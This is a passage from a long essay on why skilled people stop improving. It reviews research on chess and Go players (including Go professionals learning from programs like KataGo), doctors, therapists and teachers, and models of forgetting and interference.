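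Differences between generations may also distort the later estimate. The 2013 analysis covered only 2008 to 2011. If the later estimate rests on a similarly short period, it mostly compares 20-year-olds with different people who were already 50. Strittmatter and colleagues found that later generations play better at the same age, so this comparison would overstate the decline due to ageing.

Even if the estimated peak age of 21.6 is correct, it applies to everyone who takes up tournament chess, including those who would normally have quit, so a committed player cannot use it to predict when further work will stop helping. A commenter on Smerdon's post objected that active players over 50 with ratings above 2500 had peaked at 39 on average. That average cannot refute the estimate, because players who are still that strong after 50 are the ones who remain after selective dropout.

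Very few professional players of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, drop out early. In *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity*, Yamamura and Hayashi (2022) found that only seven of 301 professionals between 1968 and 2019 had retired before 45 because of poor results. Even so, winning rates fell steadily from about the age of 20.

This supports the view that players peak early relative to their rivals, but not necessarily in how well they play. Draws are rare in shogi and professionals play mostly each other, so their average winning rate must stay close to 50 per cent. A professional who plays as well at 40 as at 20 will win less often if the newcomers each year are stronger than the players they replace. Winning rates fell more steeply with age after 2013, when programs had begun to beat professionals, perhaps because younger players learned more from the programs.

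### Intelligence and practice in 90 Austrian careers

Average curves don't show how much people differ in what they gain from practice. Vaci, Edelsbrunner and Stern (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span*, studied 90 Austrian players who had taken intelligence tests in 2003 and 2004. They compared the scores with the players' ratings and numbers of tournament games from 1994 to 2016. More intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice, reached a higher peak and held off decline better in old age. If this is right, people differ in their return to practice at every stage of a career, and in the level at which they stop improving.

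In his 2022 article, Wiesend raised several objections. The players had volunteered in response to announcements offering information about their intelligence and personality, so they may not have been typical. Their numerical intelligence scores clustered around 98 and 126, which suggests two different groups. Each player took the tests only once, although some of the abilities they measure change with age.

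Wiesend's main objection was that the model did not treat each player's ratings as a separate career. Strong players play more games, which can look like an effect of practice if the model doesn't account for differences between players. When Wiesend applied the method to 90 randomly chosen German players, going from 20 games a year to 60 seemed to raise their ratings considerably. The effect for adults disappeared when he added an individual curve for each player.

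The objection is serious, but Wiesend's test overcorrects. A flexible curve for each player can absorb the effects of practice along with everything else about that person. If someone plays 60 games a year throughout their career, researchers cannot tell from that career alone, with any model, whether the games made the player strong. Wiesend also had no intelligence scores for the German players, so he could not test the claim that intelligent players gain more from practice.

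Wiesend also complained that Hambrick, who had recently written an article with one of the researchers, had edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. By his account, the journal rejected his critique, the researchers denied any competing interests, and the journal decided the paper needed no change. The Committee on Publication Ethics found that the journal had handled the complaint adequately. The 2019 result may be correct, but a study of 90 volunteers that uses a disputed model is not enough to rely on.

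### Ageing or saturation

Wiesend thinks ratings stay level for so long because growing knowledge makes up for slower thinking. In psychologists' terms, fluid intelligence, which includes speed and working memory, declines from early adulthood, while crystallised intelligence, which consists of acquired knowledge, holds steady or grows until about 70.

Comparing players who started at different ages can help show why improvement stops. They should level off at the same age if ageing is the cause, but after similar amounts of practice if they run out of things to learn.

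FIDE's rating lists seem to support the second possibility. Future members of the world's top ten typically joined the list at about 14, and players who never became grandmasters despite playing at least 740 games joined at about 20. Both groups levelled off about 12 years later, when they were roughly 26 and 32. However, all these players had joined between 1985 and 1989, so their 12 years ended around 2000, when the arrival of a generation trained with computers could have held both groups back. The top group also had only eight members.

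Amateurs provide some evidence that both ageing and saturation matter. In *At What Age Do Chess Players Peak?*, SmarterChess used a survey of more than 400 players to predict how much people's ratings would change in a year if they spent 20 hours a week on chess. Predicted gains shrank with age at every level, but weaker players still had room to improve at later ages. The gains reached zero at about age 50 for players rated 2000 to 2299, 58 for those rated 1700 to 1999, and 73 for those rated 1400 to 1699.

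The exact ages are not very reliable, because the survey divided players into six rating bands and seven age groups, leaving an average of fewer than ten people in each combination. Some players may also have low ratings because of a recent run of bad results, and their ratings will tend to recover even if they learn nothing.

True late starters would be the most useful people to study, but records of them are scarce. Charness, quoted in Nautilus, thinks a four-year-old beginner would probably learn about twice as fast as her father. If he is right, age reduces how much people gain from practice as well as their ability to use what they have learned.

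Wiesend reports that the German senior champion Jefim Rotstein started at 58 with a rating of 2215, reached 2418 at 72 and was still at 2330 at 86. He is sometimes described as immune to ageing, but to start at 2215 he must have already played a great deal of chess, and part of the rise may have been his rating catching up with skill he already had.

Other players have come close to their best results late in life. In 1999, at 68, Viktor Korchnoi ranked 16th in the world with a rating only 20 points below his lifetime best. Vassily Smyslov reached the final of the matches to choose a world championship challenger at 63. These careers rule out a fixed age at which every strong player must fall far below their peak. They are weak evidence about typical players, because people remember Korchnoi for being so unusual.

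*Estimated Age Effects in Athletic Events and Chess* compares the best performances on record at each age. The best chess performances decline steadily from 35 to about 70 and faster after that, though much less than the best running or swimming performances. This method largely avoids the problem of weaker players dropping out. However, fewer people compete at 80 than at 35, and a smaller group will usually have a weaker best player even if age has no effect.

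None of these comparisons can show what veterans are still learning. Researchers could investigate this by testing the same players at 40 and again at 60, in fast and slow games. If the players' knowledge had grown while their thinking had slowed, their play should have declined more in the fast games. Even then, researchers could not tell whether the players had learned new concepts or new chunks.

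## Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Chess records rarely show whether veterans stop improving because of their own limits or because nobody can teach them anything more. The first case is an individual plateau, where a person stops improving although other people already know better methods. The second is a community plateau, where even the best practitioners are stuck because nobody has found a better method. New knowledge can end a community plateau without any change in people's brains.

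The board game Go provides a rare test of whether top experts can still improve. For decades, its leading professionals could learn only from each other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and by the end of 2017 anyone could download a program stronger than any human. If professionals had already reached the limits of the human brain, learning from these programs should hardly have improved their play.

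In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The rules take minutes to learn, but the first two moves can be played in about 130,000 ways, compared with 400 in chess. Players learn to recognise local patterns of stones and to work out long sequences in their heads. Future professionals start as children, and the Japanese champion Cho Chikun qualified before he was 12. Until 2017, professionals studied books and old games, and met after matches to argue about which moves had been mistakes, with no way of checking who was right.

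### Sixty-six flat years

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, and looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. In every position, KataGo picked its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the human chose. Then, in percentage points,

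decision quality = 100 − (winning chance after the program's move − winning chance after the human's move)

If the program's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the human's gives 52, the human's move scores 97.

The study's novelty score for a game is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. A game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 scores 50. Scores tend to fall over time because, as the database grows, it takes more moves to reach a new sequence.

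Average decision quality stayed nearly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose clearly. Novelty also jumped. Allowing for the player and the stage of the game, the move that made a game novel was about 0.61 points worse than other moves before the programs arrived, but only about 0.09 points worse afterwards. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that novel moves now contributed more to better decisions than familiar ones. Novel moves did improve more, but remained very slightly worse on average.

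The profession may still have learned during the 66 years when the line was flat. Shin and colleagues adjusted for differences between players, so their yearly figures reflect how the same people's play changed over time. The line would also be flat if each generation had started out stronger than the last and then stayed level, or if players gained from new ideas but lost as much to ageing. The line shows that gains and losses within careers roughly cancelled out before 2016, and that the same people began to improve afterwards.

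The one small exception was in the first ten moves, where quality seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen back. Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals may have found better openings but dropped them because they could not tell that the openings were better. If so, professionals lacked feedback as well as ideas.

The graph of these results shows the average over players, and the narrow band around the line shows the uncertainty in that average, not the range between the weakest and strongest players. With millions of moves, researchers can estimate an average very precisely even when players differ a great deal. Readers can easily misread the graph, as the writer Henrik Karlsson did when he took it to mean that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest players of the years before AlphaGo. He corrected himself after a reader, Gwern, pointed out the error.

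### Who improved, and how quickly

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed the first thirty moves of each of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. In February 2017, Leela became the first publicly available program to surpass the best humans. Before then, a professional's average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's choice. Afterwards the gap was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 per cent. The improvement grew gradually, from about 0.2 points in the first full quarter to about 1.3 by the end of 2019.

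That average gain is slightly larger than the standard deviation between players, which was 0.67 points, so a typical professional after 2017 played the opening about as well as a clearly above-average one had before. This is a large change for people who had been professionals for years, but the weakest players were still well behind the former champions.

Serious errors became rarer. Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Before 2017, players made about one such error in every six openings, and afterwards they made a third fewer. The worst mistake in an opening shrank by 22 per cent on average. It had already been shrinking by 0.03 points a quarter, and after Leela's release it shrank by an additional 0.23 points a quarter on top of that.

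AlphaGo's victory alone did little to improve human play. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found hardly any change in the 19 months after the Lee Sedol match. Clear improvement began after October 2017, when Leela Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaGo's successor, came out. Players could see AlphaGo's moves in published games, but they could enter any position into Leela Zero and see its response to each alternative move.

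Several comparisons suggest that the programs caused the improvement. Professionals doing military service, who had no access to the programs, did not improve. Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had shown less interest in AlphaGo. Choi and colleagues also found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, so having a practice partner available at any time was not enough. Cheating is an unlikely explanation, because most of the improvement came before the pandemic moved many matches online.

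Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, although the two groups had followed the same trend before 2017. Younger players' share of wins against older ones rose from 53.1 to 58.5 per cent. Choi and colleagues had no records of who used the programs, so they could not tell whether younger players studied with them more or learned more from each hour. Play also improved in games between two older players, though less, so at least some older players had levelled off because they lacked better teaching, not because they were too old to learn.

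Weaker players also gained slightly more. The gap between players and the program narrowed by up to 49 per cent among the bottom fifth and by up to 45 per cent among the top tenth, so even the best players had a lot to learn. One likely reason for the difference is that leading professionals used to discuss the latest ideas mainly with each other, whereas a free program is available to everyone.

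### Better openings, the same middle game

Almost all the improvement came early in the game. Shin, Kim and Kim found clear gains in moves 1 to 50 and no visible change in moves 51 to 140, although professionals lose the most ground to the program in that middle stretch. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern by age. Younger players gained 0.203 points a move more than older players over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 more over the first 180. These averages imply an extra gain of about 0.02 points a move between moves 31 and 180, a tenth of that in the first 30.

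Gao, Zhang and Li (2022), in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, used KataGo to analyse 98,525 complete games by 2,007 professionals. After 2016, the share of moves that matched KataGo's choice rose sharply for the first 50 moves of a game and much more slowly for later moves.

Choi and colleagues suggest that players had most to learn in the opening because uncertainty is greatest there, and that positions become easier to judge as the board fills up. This explanation does not fit the middle game, where professionals make their most damaging moves. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest, more plausibly, that middle-game positions are too complicated and varied for players to extract new principles from them. Players meet similar openings repeatedly, but in the middle game they have to calculate long fights they have never seen before. A program can do this calculation for them while they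 study, but not during a match.

Professionals therefore seem to have been on two different plateaus. Many improved in the opening within three years of getting stronger programs to learn from, so they had not reached the limits of their brains there. Limits on memory and calculation are a more likely explanation for the middle-game plateau, but this is unproven. Shin, Kim and Kim's data end in March 2020, and players may need longer to work out how to learn middle-game play from a program.

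Better openings also help less in games between humans than the program's percentages suggest. A gain of 0.76 percentage points on each of a player's 15 opening moves would raise the chance of winning by about 11 points if a program played the rest of the game for both sides. In actual games, Choi and colleagues found that a full-point increase in the average quality of a player's opening moves was associated with only a 2.6-point higher chance of winning. At that rate, the average improvement of 0.76 points would win about two more games in every hundred against an opponent who had not improved. Humans make much larger mistakes later in the game, which often outweigh a good start.

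Even the best professional remains well behind the programs. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a three-game match with KataGo and won the other two. *"Humanity's Representative" Shin Jin-seo Surpasses AI with Two Stones* (Cheon, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, states that Shin had a two-stone handicap in the second game, which he won by four and a half points. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the handicap. Two stones is a big advantage between professionals, and Shin still needed 290 moves and nearly five hours to win that game.

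### Understanding or memory

Players could have improved simply by memorising the programs' openings. Shin and colleagues (2023) tested this in several ways. In one test, they left out the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of all human moves in their data, and the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016. Karlsson writes that memorisable moves account for 40 per cent of the improvement, but that figure is a share of all moves, and the researchers did not estimate how much of the improvement came from memorisable ones.

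The researchers also found that quality rose in moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have departed from every sequence on record, so nobody can have memorised the whole position. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's best line. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if those moves had been on record before 2016. Human play after 2016 still looked just as novel, so players were not only repeating sequences that a program had played first.

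These tests rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, but players could still have memorised smaller pieces. A corner of the board can be familiar even when the whole position is new, so at move 30 a player can repeat a sequence learned for that corner. A memorised move would also count as different if it was the program's second choice, which may be almost as good as its first. Professionals also prepare for departures from the best line. Shin Jin-seo, whom Choi and colleagues quote, uses a program to predict his opponents' early moves.

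There is some evidence that professionals have learned new concepts as well as new chunks. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) describes principles that generations of professionals handed down and that the programs have since overturned, such as the rule that invading a corner early gives up more than it gains. Dropping a rule like this changes how a player judges many positions. It is less clear whether players have replaced the old rules with better general ideas or with a long list of cases.

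Karlsson suggests that players improved by absorbing huge numbers of examples, and that their old habit of looking for explanations may have held them back. A strong amateur who replied to him described a more deliberate way of learning. When the program proposes a move that seems to have an obvious refutation, players try the refutation, see it fail and work out which nearby stone made the difference. They then know when the move works and can use it in positions they haven't studied with the program. Both descriptions may be accurate, since players who study thousands of such examples will recognise the deciding stone faster each time.

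Recent accounts from the profession emphasise copying. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, said that he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". The user towforce quotes the remark from MIT Technology Review in a thread on the chess forum TalkChess, *Article - AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think* (2026). Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who practise reproducing KataGo's moves every day, and reports that Shin Jin-seo matches the program's move more than 37 per cent of the time.

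The 37 per cent figure is weak evidence of copying. Professionals' opening moves since 1950 matched KataGo's choice about 40 per cent of the time, and players made many of those moves decades before the program existed, so strong players often find the same move as a program without having seen the program play it. The two figures are not directly comparable, because matches are more common in some parts of the game than in others.

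### When Go professionals peak

In *Age and the development of professional strength* (2015), the forum user ez4u plotted the career ratings of the 19 Japanese professionals who had reached the highest yearly ratings since 1951. They peaked at very different ages, with Ishida at 25, Kato at 40, and Sakata and Fujisawa in their mid-forties. Strong chess players have also varied widely in when they peaked, though world champions and their opponents typically improved only until about 35 and stayed level for the next ten years.

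The Go curves stop at age 50, so they do not show how far players eventually decline. Sakata and Fujisawa began their careers before 1951, and the ratings would miss any peak before then. The 19 players were among the most successful in Japan, and less successful professionals may have peaked at other ages.

Successful players have become much younger. According to ez4u, people still commonly believed in 1971 that a player in his twenties could not become champion, although Rin Kaiho's rapid rise in the 1960s had already made this doubtful. Gao and colleagues found that the average age of players in recorded games was between 30 and 50 before 1990 and then fell quickly to below 30. The cause is probably changes in training and competition, especially as China and South Korea caught up with Japan, since human brains cannot have changed that much in a few decades.

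Lee Sedol described the gap between generations in September 2026, saying that he and Shin Jin-seo were as far apart as heaven and earth. *AI Advances Since AlphaGo*, a report in the Korean newspaper Financial News (Jang, 2026), also quotes him as saying that Go is an example of how quickly people improve when they understand and learn from AI. Lee may have been modest, but he was one of the strongest players of the last generation to reach the top without learning from AI.

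As in chess, ratings do not show whether a player has declined or everyone else has improved. Gao and colleagues' dataset could help, because it includes players' dates of birth and KataGo's analysis of every move. Researchers could use it to compare how well the same professionals played at 25 and at 45, and to check whether those who levelled off before 2016 got worse in the middle game while their openings improved.

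## Doctors, therapists and teachers whose skill levels off early

Ordinary professions are a good place to look for individual plateaus, because a doctor who has fallen behind can usually find the better treatment in a guideline that colleagues already follow. Before 2016, a Go professional could not look up the best opening moves, because nobody knew them. In the 2014 meta-analysis, practice explained almost none of the differences in performance between professionals, but that figure does not measure whether any of them improve over the years. Other researchers have compared doctors of different ages, or followed the same therapists and teachers as they gained experience.

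### Older doctors and their patients

*The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviews 59 articles that relate doctors' knowledge or quality of care to their age or years in practice. In 32 of the articles' 62 sets of results, older or more experienced doctors did worse on every measure. In another 13, they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Thirteen showed no link. In two, performance improved at first and then got worse, and only two showed an advantage for experience without a later decline.

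The results were most consistent for knowledge, where younger doctors did better in all 12 studies. In one survey of 1,211 doctors, those under 40 were more likely to believe in heart attack treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in giving lidocaine as a precaution, which trials had discredited. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that older doctors had lost any skill, since they may have learned what was then the correct treatment as students and never revised it.

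Choudhry and colleagues counted results without estimating an average effect, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. They also treated age and experience as interchangeable, which makes it impossible to separate ageing from a lack of learning. Only seven of the studies measured patient outcomes. In the strongest of these, which covered 39,007 people with heart attacks, mortality rose by 0.5 per cent for every year since the doctor had graduated. The standard error was 0.27, so even this result could be due to chance.

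Older doctors might also have worse results because they see sicker patients. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, largely avoided this problem by studying hospitalists, who treat only hospital inpatients and work in shifts, so a patient's doctor depends mostly on the day of admission. The study covered 736,537 admissions of people aged 65 or over and compared doctors within the same hospital. After adjustment for other differences, 10.8 per cent of patients died within 30 days when their doctor was under 40, 11.1 per cent when the doctor was 40 to 49, 11.3 per cent when the doctor was 50 to 59 and 12.1 per cent when the doctor was 60 or over. If age is the cause, one extra patient dies for every 77 treated by a doctor aged 60 or over instead of one under 40.

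Among the busiest third of doctors, who had more than about 200 admissions a year, age made no difference to patients' odds of dying, but among the least busy third those odds rose by 19 per cent for every ten years of the doctor's age. Seeing many patients may maintain a doctor's skills, but doctors whose skills are declining may also see fewer patients, by choice or under pressure.

Tsugawa and colleagues consider it just as likely that the generations trained differently. Hospital medicine became a speciality only in the 1990s, so many of the older hospitalists probably started out in primary care. The young doctors in the study learned the job as it now exists, and they may still have better results at 60.

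The evidence on surgeons points the other way. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies with 7.3 million patients, 14 of them about surgeons. Older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, and in some studies younger surgeons had more complications. The three studies of non-surgical care tended to favour younger doctors. Another review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, found no clear link between experience and quality overall, but found that experienced doctors gave safer care, particularly in surgery.

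Surgeons may keep improving for longer because they can see at once when a patient bleeds. But surgeons as a group could also appear to keep improving if those who notice their hands getting worse stop operating. Heybati and colleagues rated every study as having at least a moderate risk of bias, and the age at which a surgeon counted as "older" ranged from 45 to 65.

### Therapists followed over time

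In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues used a better design, because they followed the same therapists over time. They analysed 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at a large American university's counselling centre. Patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms and relationships before every session, and the centre assigned them to therapists mainly by who was free.

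Patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations on average, about as much as in clinical trials. But the therapists' results got slightly worse, by 0.012 standard deviations a year. At that rate, a therapist would lose about an eighth of the average benefit in ten years. The decline remained after Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, the number of sessions, and the therapist's age and caseload.

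Of the 170 therapists, 67 had results that improved over time, but half of the therapists had seen 19 patients or fewer, so many of those trends must be noise. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for small caseloads, and it implies that the yearly change varied between therapists with a standard deviation of about 0.017. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the therapists really were improving, but only about 3 per cent of all the therapists were improving by more than 0.02 a year.

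The study provides little evidence about decades of practice, because therapists contributed only 4.7 years of data on average, and half of them less than 2.6. Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the study with 241 therapists at a German university clinic and found largely no link between experience and results. Experienced therapists did seem to need fewer sessions to achieve the same improvement. If that holds up, they had become more efficient, which patients' final scores cannot show.

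*The role of deliberate practice* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) also found that therapists' years of experience did not predict their results, but the time they spent improving specific skills did. Ericsson would have expected this. However, the analysis covered only 17 therapists, and the more conscientious ones may both practise more and do better for other reasons.

### How a method can flatten teachers' progress

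Schools test pupils every year, so economists can estimate how much each teacher raises scores above what pupils' earlier results would predict. In 2004 the economist Jonah Rockoff found that teachers improved quickly at first and then levelled off within about ten years. The finding became popular among policymakers, and Bill Gates said in 2009 that teaching quality stops changing after three years.

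Papay and Kraft (2014) argue in *Productivity Returns to Experience in the Teacher Labor Market* that the plateau is partly a product of the method used to estimate it. A teacher gains one year of experience with every calendar year, so researchers cannot separate what she has learned from the effect of a change in every classroom, such as a new curriculum. Chess researchers have the same problem with age and date. Rockoff dealt with this for teachers by assuming that they gain nothing from experience after their tenth year, and so attributed any change in veterans' results to the calendar year.

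Suppose veterans gain one point a year and nothing else in the schools changes. Rockoff's method attributes that point to the calendar year and subtracts it from everyone's progress. The veterans then appear to stand still, and a novice who gains three points a year appears to gain two. In simulations of steady but slowing improvement, Papay and Kraft found that this method underestimated a teacher's total gain over 30 years by nearly 40 per cent. Another common method, which groups teachers into bands of experience and assumes no improvement within a band, underestimated it by up to 68 per cent.

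Papay and Kraft assumed instead that each year's new teachers start out equally good. This could also be wrong, and their estimate would be too low if recruits were getting better. They compared the methods on more than 3,500 teachers in a large school district in the southern United States. With their method and the two older ones, teachers raised pupils' maths scores by about 0.08 standard deviations more after five years than as novices, and reading scores by about 0.05. The maths gain would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Teachers made only about half of their total career improvement in these five years.

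According to The Hechinger Report's *Debunking the myth that teachers stop improving after five years*, teachers gained about half as much between their fifth and fifteenth years as in their first five. Because the later period is twice as long, they improved about a quarter as fast per year. The data after year 15 are unclear. Rockoff told The Hechinger Report that he stands by his analysis and sees no meaningful difference between a plateau and very slow improvement. That is reasonable for a school deciding whom to hire, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting improvement over much longer careers.

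Selective dropout can also hide improvement. *Do teachers get better with experience?* (2026), from the British teacher-training institute NIoT, describes a study of North Carolina teachers by the economist Matthew Wiswall. He found continuing gains in maths, though more of a plateau in reading. The teachers who had been best at the start were also the most likely to leave, which offset the improvement among those who stayed. A comparison of novices with veterans would therefore have shown almost no difference.

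NIoT adds that, by Wiswall's estimates, maths scores would be a standard deviation higher if every teacher taught until retirement. This is hard to believe, since it is about six times the career gain that Papay and Kraft's figures imply. Wiswall's method relies on the few teachers who took breaks, because a break adds calendar years without adding experience. In Papay and Kraft's simulations, a small dip in performance just before or after a break could make the 30-year estimate too high or too low by more than half.

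### Trainee doctors who stop gaining

Alexander's *Why Do Test Scores Plateau?*, an earlier post than his one on decay and interference, compares the examination results of American doctors in different years of specialist training. The scores are scaled so that the average across all years is 500 and the standard deviation is 100. These are the results for surgery:

| Year of training | Score | Gain on the year before | Questions answered correctly |
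|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 399 | – | 62% |
| 2 | 493 | 94 | 70% |
| 3 | 543 | 50 | 75% |
| 4 | 565 | 22 | 76% |
| 5 | 570 | 5 | 77% |

By the fifth year, the trainees have almost stopped improving but still get nearly a quarter of the questions wrong. The examination was hard enough to measure further progress, and some of the psychiatrists Alexander knows regularly score in the high 600s or low 700s on their own examination. Ageing is very unlikely to be the cause after only four years.

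Alexander also considered whether trainees stop trying near the end of their training. Internal medicine takes three years, psychiatry four and surgery five. If trainees put in less effort before finishing, those in internal medicine should have gained less in their third year than the others, but all three groups gained about 50 points. He also doubts that teaching decreases, since his own programme kept the same hours of lectures every year.

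The figures compare different people, because nobody followed a single class for five years. Alexander notes that many doctors spend one year in surgery and then move to another field. If they took the examination and did badly, their departure would exaggerate the gain in the second year, but it would not explain why the gains almost disappear by the fifth year.

### Forgetting as fast as learning

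Alexander's best guess is that the trainees forget as much as they learn. In the simplest version of this decay account, a doctor who learns *a* new facts a year and loses a share *f* of the K facts she knows will level off when

a = f × K, which gives K = a/f

If she learns 1,000 facts a year and forgets at a rate of 20 per cent a year, she levels off at 5,000. Starting from nothing, after t years she knows

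K = (a/f) × (1 − e^(−ft))

She reaches 86 per cent of her limit after ten years and 98 per cent after twenty. If she studied twice as much, she would level off just as early, but at 10,000 facts. If she instead forgot half as quickly, her limit would also be 10,000, but she would be only 63 per cent of the way there after ten years and still improving in her third decade. People with good memories should therefore plateau later and at a higher level.

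In *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference*, Alexander describes a model in which a doctor's knowledge depends on how often she sees each disease. Suppose five diseases turn up every week, another five every month and five more every year. A doctor who forgets any disease she hasn't seen for a week will only ever know five, while one who remembers for a year will know all fifteen. This fits the finding that age made no difference among the busiest hospital doctors, who see rare conditions more often.

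The trainee surgeons' scores fit the formula less well. The formula predicts that each year's gain is the same fraction of the previous year's, but the trainees' gains were 53, then 44, then 23 per cent of the year before. Under the formula, even the 53 per cent figure would mean that trainees forget nearly half of what they know every year, although they use much of it at work.

In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick reported tests of 733 people who had studied Spanish at school, some of them fifty years earlier. They had forgotten a lot in the first three to six years, but then hardly any more for up to three decades, even though most had rarely used the language. Some memories evidently become close to permanent.

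If professionals permanently retain even a small share of what they learn, forgetting alone would slow the growth of their knowledge but not stop it. Suppose the doctor keeps 100 of each year's 1,000 facts for good and forgets the other 900 at the same rate as before. The fading facts level off at 4,500, but the permanent ones keep accumulating, so she knows about 4,900 facts after ten years and 8,500 after forty.

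Spaced review should help her further. In a study they published in 1993, Bahrick and three members of his family learned foreign words and reviewed them at different intervals. Thirteen sessions eight weeks apart worked about as well as 26 sessions two weeks apart. The rate of forgetting thus depends partly on when reviews happen, and a professional could raise her plateau without studying longer. At work, however, the timing of her reviews depends on which patients happen to come in.

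Medical facts can also go out of date. A doctor may perfectly remember learning that lidocaine prevents deaths after a heart attack, but medicine has since abandoned that claim. If 5 per cent of useful facts become obsolete each year, even the permanent store stops growing at 100/0.05, or 2,000 facts. The formula K = a/f works better if *f* includes facts that medicine has abandoned as well as those the doctor has forgotten. On this account, doctors should level off sooner than people in fields where knowledge lasts, such as chess endgames or Latin.

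### Interference between similar memories

On Alexander's other account, interference, a doctor levels off because similar diseases blur together in her memory, so the limit applies only to medicine.

Laboratory experiments support the basic idea. In 1957 the psychologist Benton Underwood compared studies in which people learned a list of words and tried to recall it a day later. People who had learned no other lists forgot roughly a quarter of the words, while those who had already learned many lists forgot most of them. Later experiments found that recall recovers when people switch to a different kind of material, as expected if the limit applies only to similar material.

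But lists of unrelated words are a poor model of a profession. A cardiologist who reads about a new heart drug can connect it to what she already knows, and she will probably remember more of it than a beginner would. If knowing more about a subject simply caused more interference, the people who knew most would find it hardest to learn more. Go professionals had studied openings since childhood, yet they got better at them within three years of getting better programs.

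Alexander's own evidence concerns how many words someone can learn in a day, which he admits is different from how much they can learn in a lifetime. One of his anecdotes fits decay better than interference. He earned a degree in obstetrics in 2012 and had forgotten nearly all of it five years later, though he had been practising psychiatry, which is too different to interfere much. Interference probably makes very similar cases harder to keep apart, but there is little evidence that it stops whole careers from progressing.

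### Practice without useful feedback

Neither account explains why Goldberg's therapists stopped improving at something that depends more on judgement than on factual knowledge. In his 1992 comparison of professions, James Shanteau found that livestock judges, test pilots and accountants generally showed expertise, while psychiatrists, court judges and personnel selectors generally did not. Doctors and nurses did well at some tasks and badly at others. He attributed the difference mainly to the work, arguing that people become expert at tasks that recur in much the same form, provide feedback and concern things more than human behaviour.

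The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying how firefighters make good decisions under pressure. But in 2009 they agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition if the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Without these conditions, experience tends to increase people's confidence more than their accuracy.

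Psychotherapy fits this explanation well, although the therapists in Goldberg's study could see their patients' scores at any time. A score shows that a patient is getting worse, but not whether the cause was a particular remark or decision by the therapist or something outside therapy, such as a divorce. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* notes that therapists do not necessarily get the feedback they need to assess their decisions. Only one result improved with experience. Fewer patients left after one or two sessions, and therapists learn of such departures within days.

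Doctors often see too few patients to learn from experience which of two treatments works better. Suppose that 12 per cent of patients die on an old treatment and 10 per cent on a new one. A trial would need about 3,800 patients on each treatment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A hospital doctor who treated 200 such patients a year, half with each treatment, would need 38 years to see that many. However carefully she followed her own cases, she could not learn from them what one published trial could teach her, so she depends on reading to keep up. Surgeons can learn more easily from their own mistakes during an operation, but they have the same difficulty learning which operations help patients live longer.

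Teachers are somewhere in between. They can tell immediately when they lose control of a class, and learning to keep control is one of the main things novices do in their first years. It is harder to see whether pupils have understood fractions, and the yearly test comes too late for the teacher to connect the results with a particular explanation. Podolsky and Darling-Hammond write in *Think Again* that teachers improve most over the years in schools that support professional learning and collaboration.

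If professionals stop improving because they lack feedback, veterans should start improving again when they get it. Papay and Kraft cite evidence that experienced teachers become more effective when they go through a rigorous evaluation programme. An evaluator who watches a lesson can tell the teacher which explanation confused the class, which is more specific feedback than Goldberg's therapists could get from a falling score.

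## Words and chess patterns learned over a lifetime

Therapists may have learned a great deal over ten years even if their patients do no better than before, because results reflect only the knowledge that helps patients recover. Counting what people know is a more direct way to find out whether they keep learning. Psychologists have counted the words people know and estimated how many patterns chess masters remember, though nobody has found a way to count concepts.

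### Vocabulary at 20 and at 60

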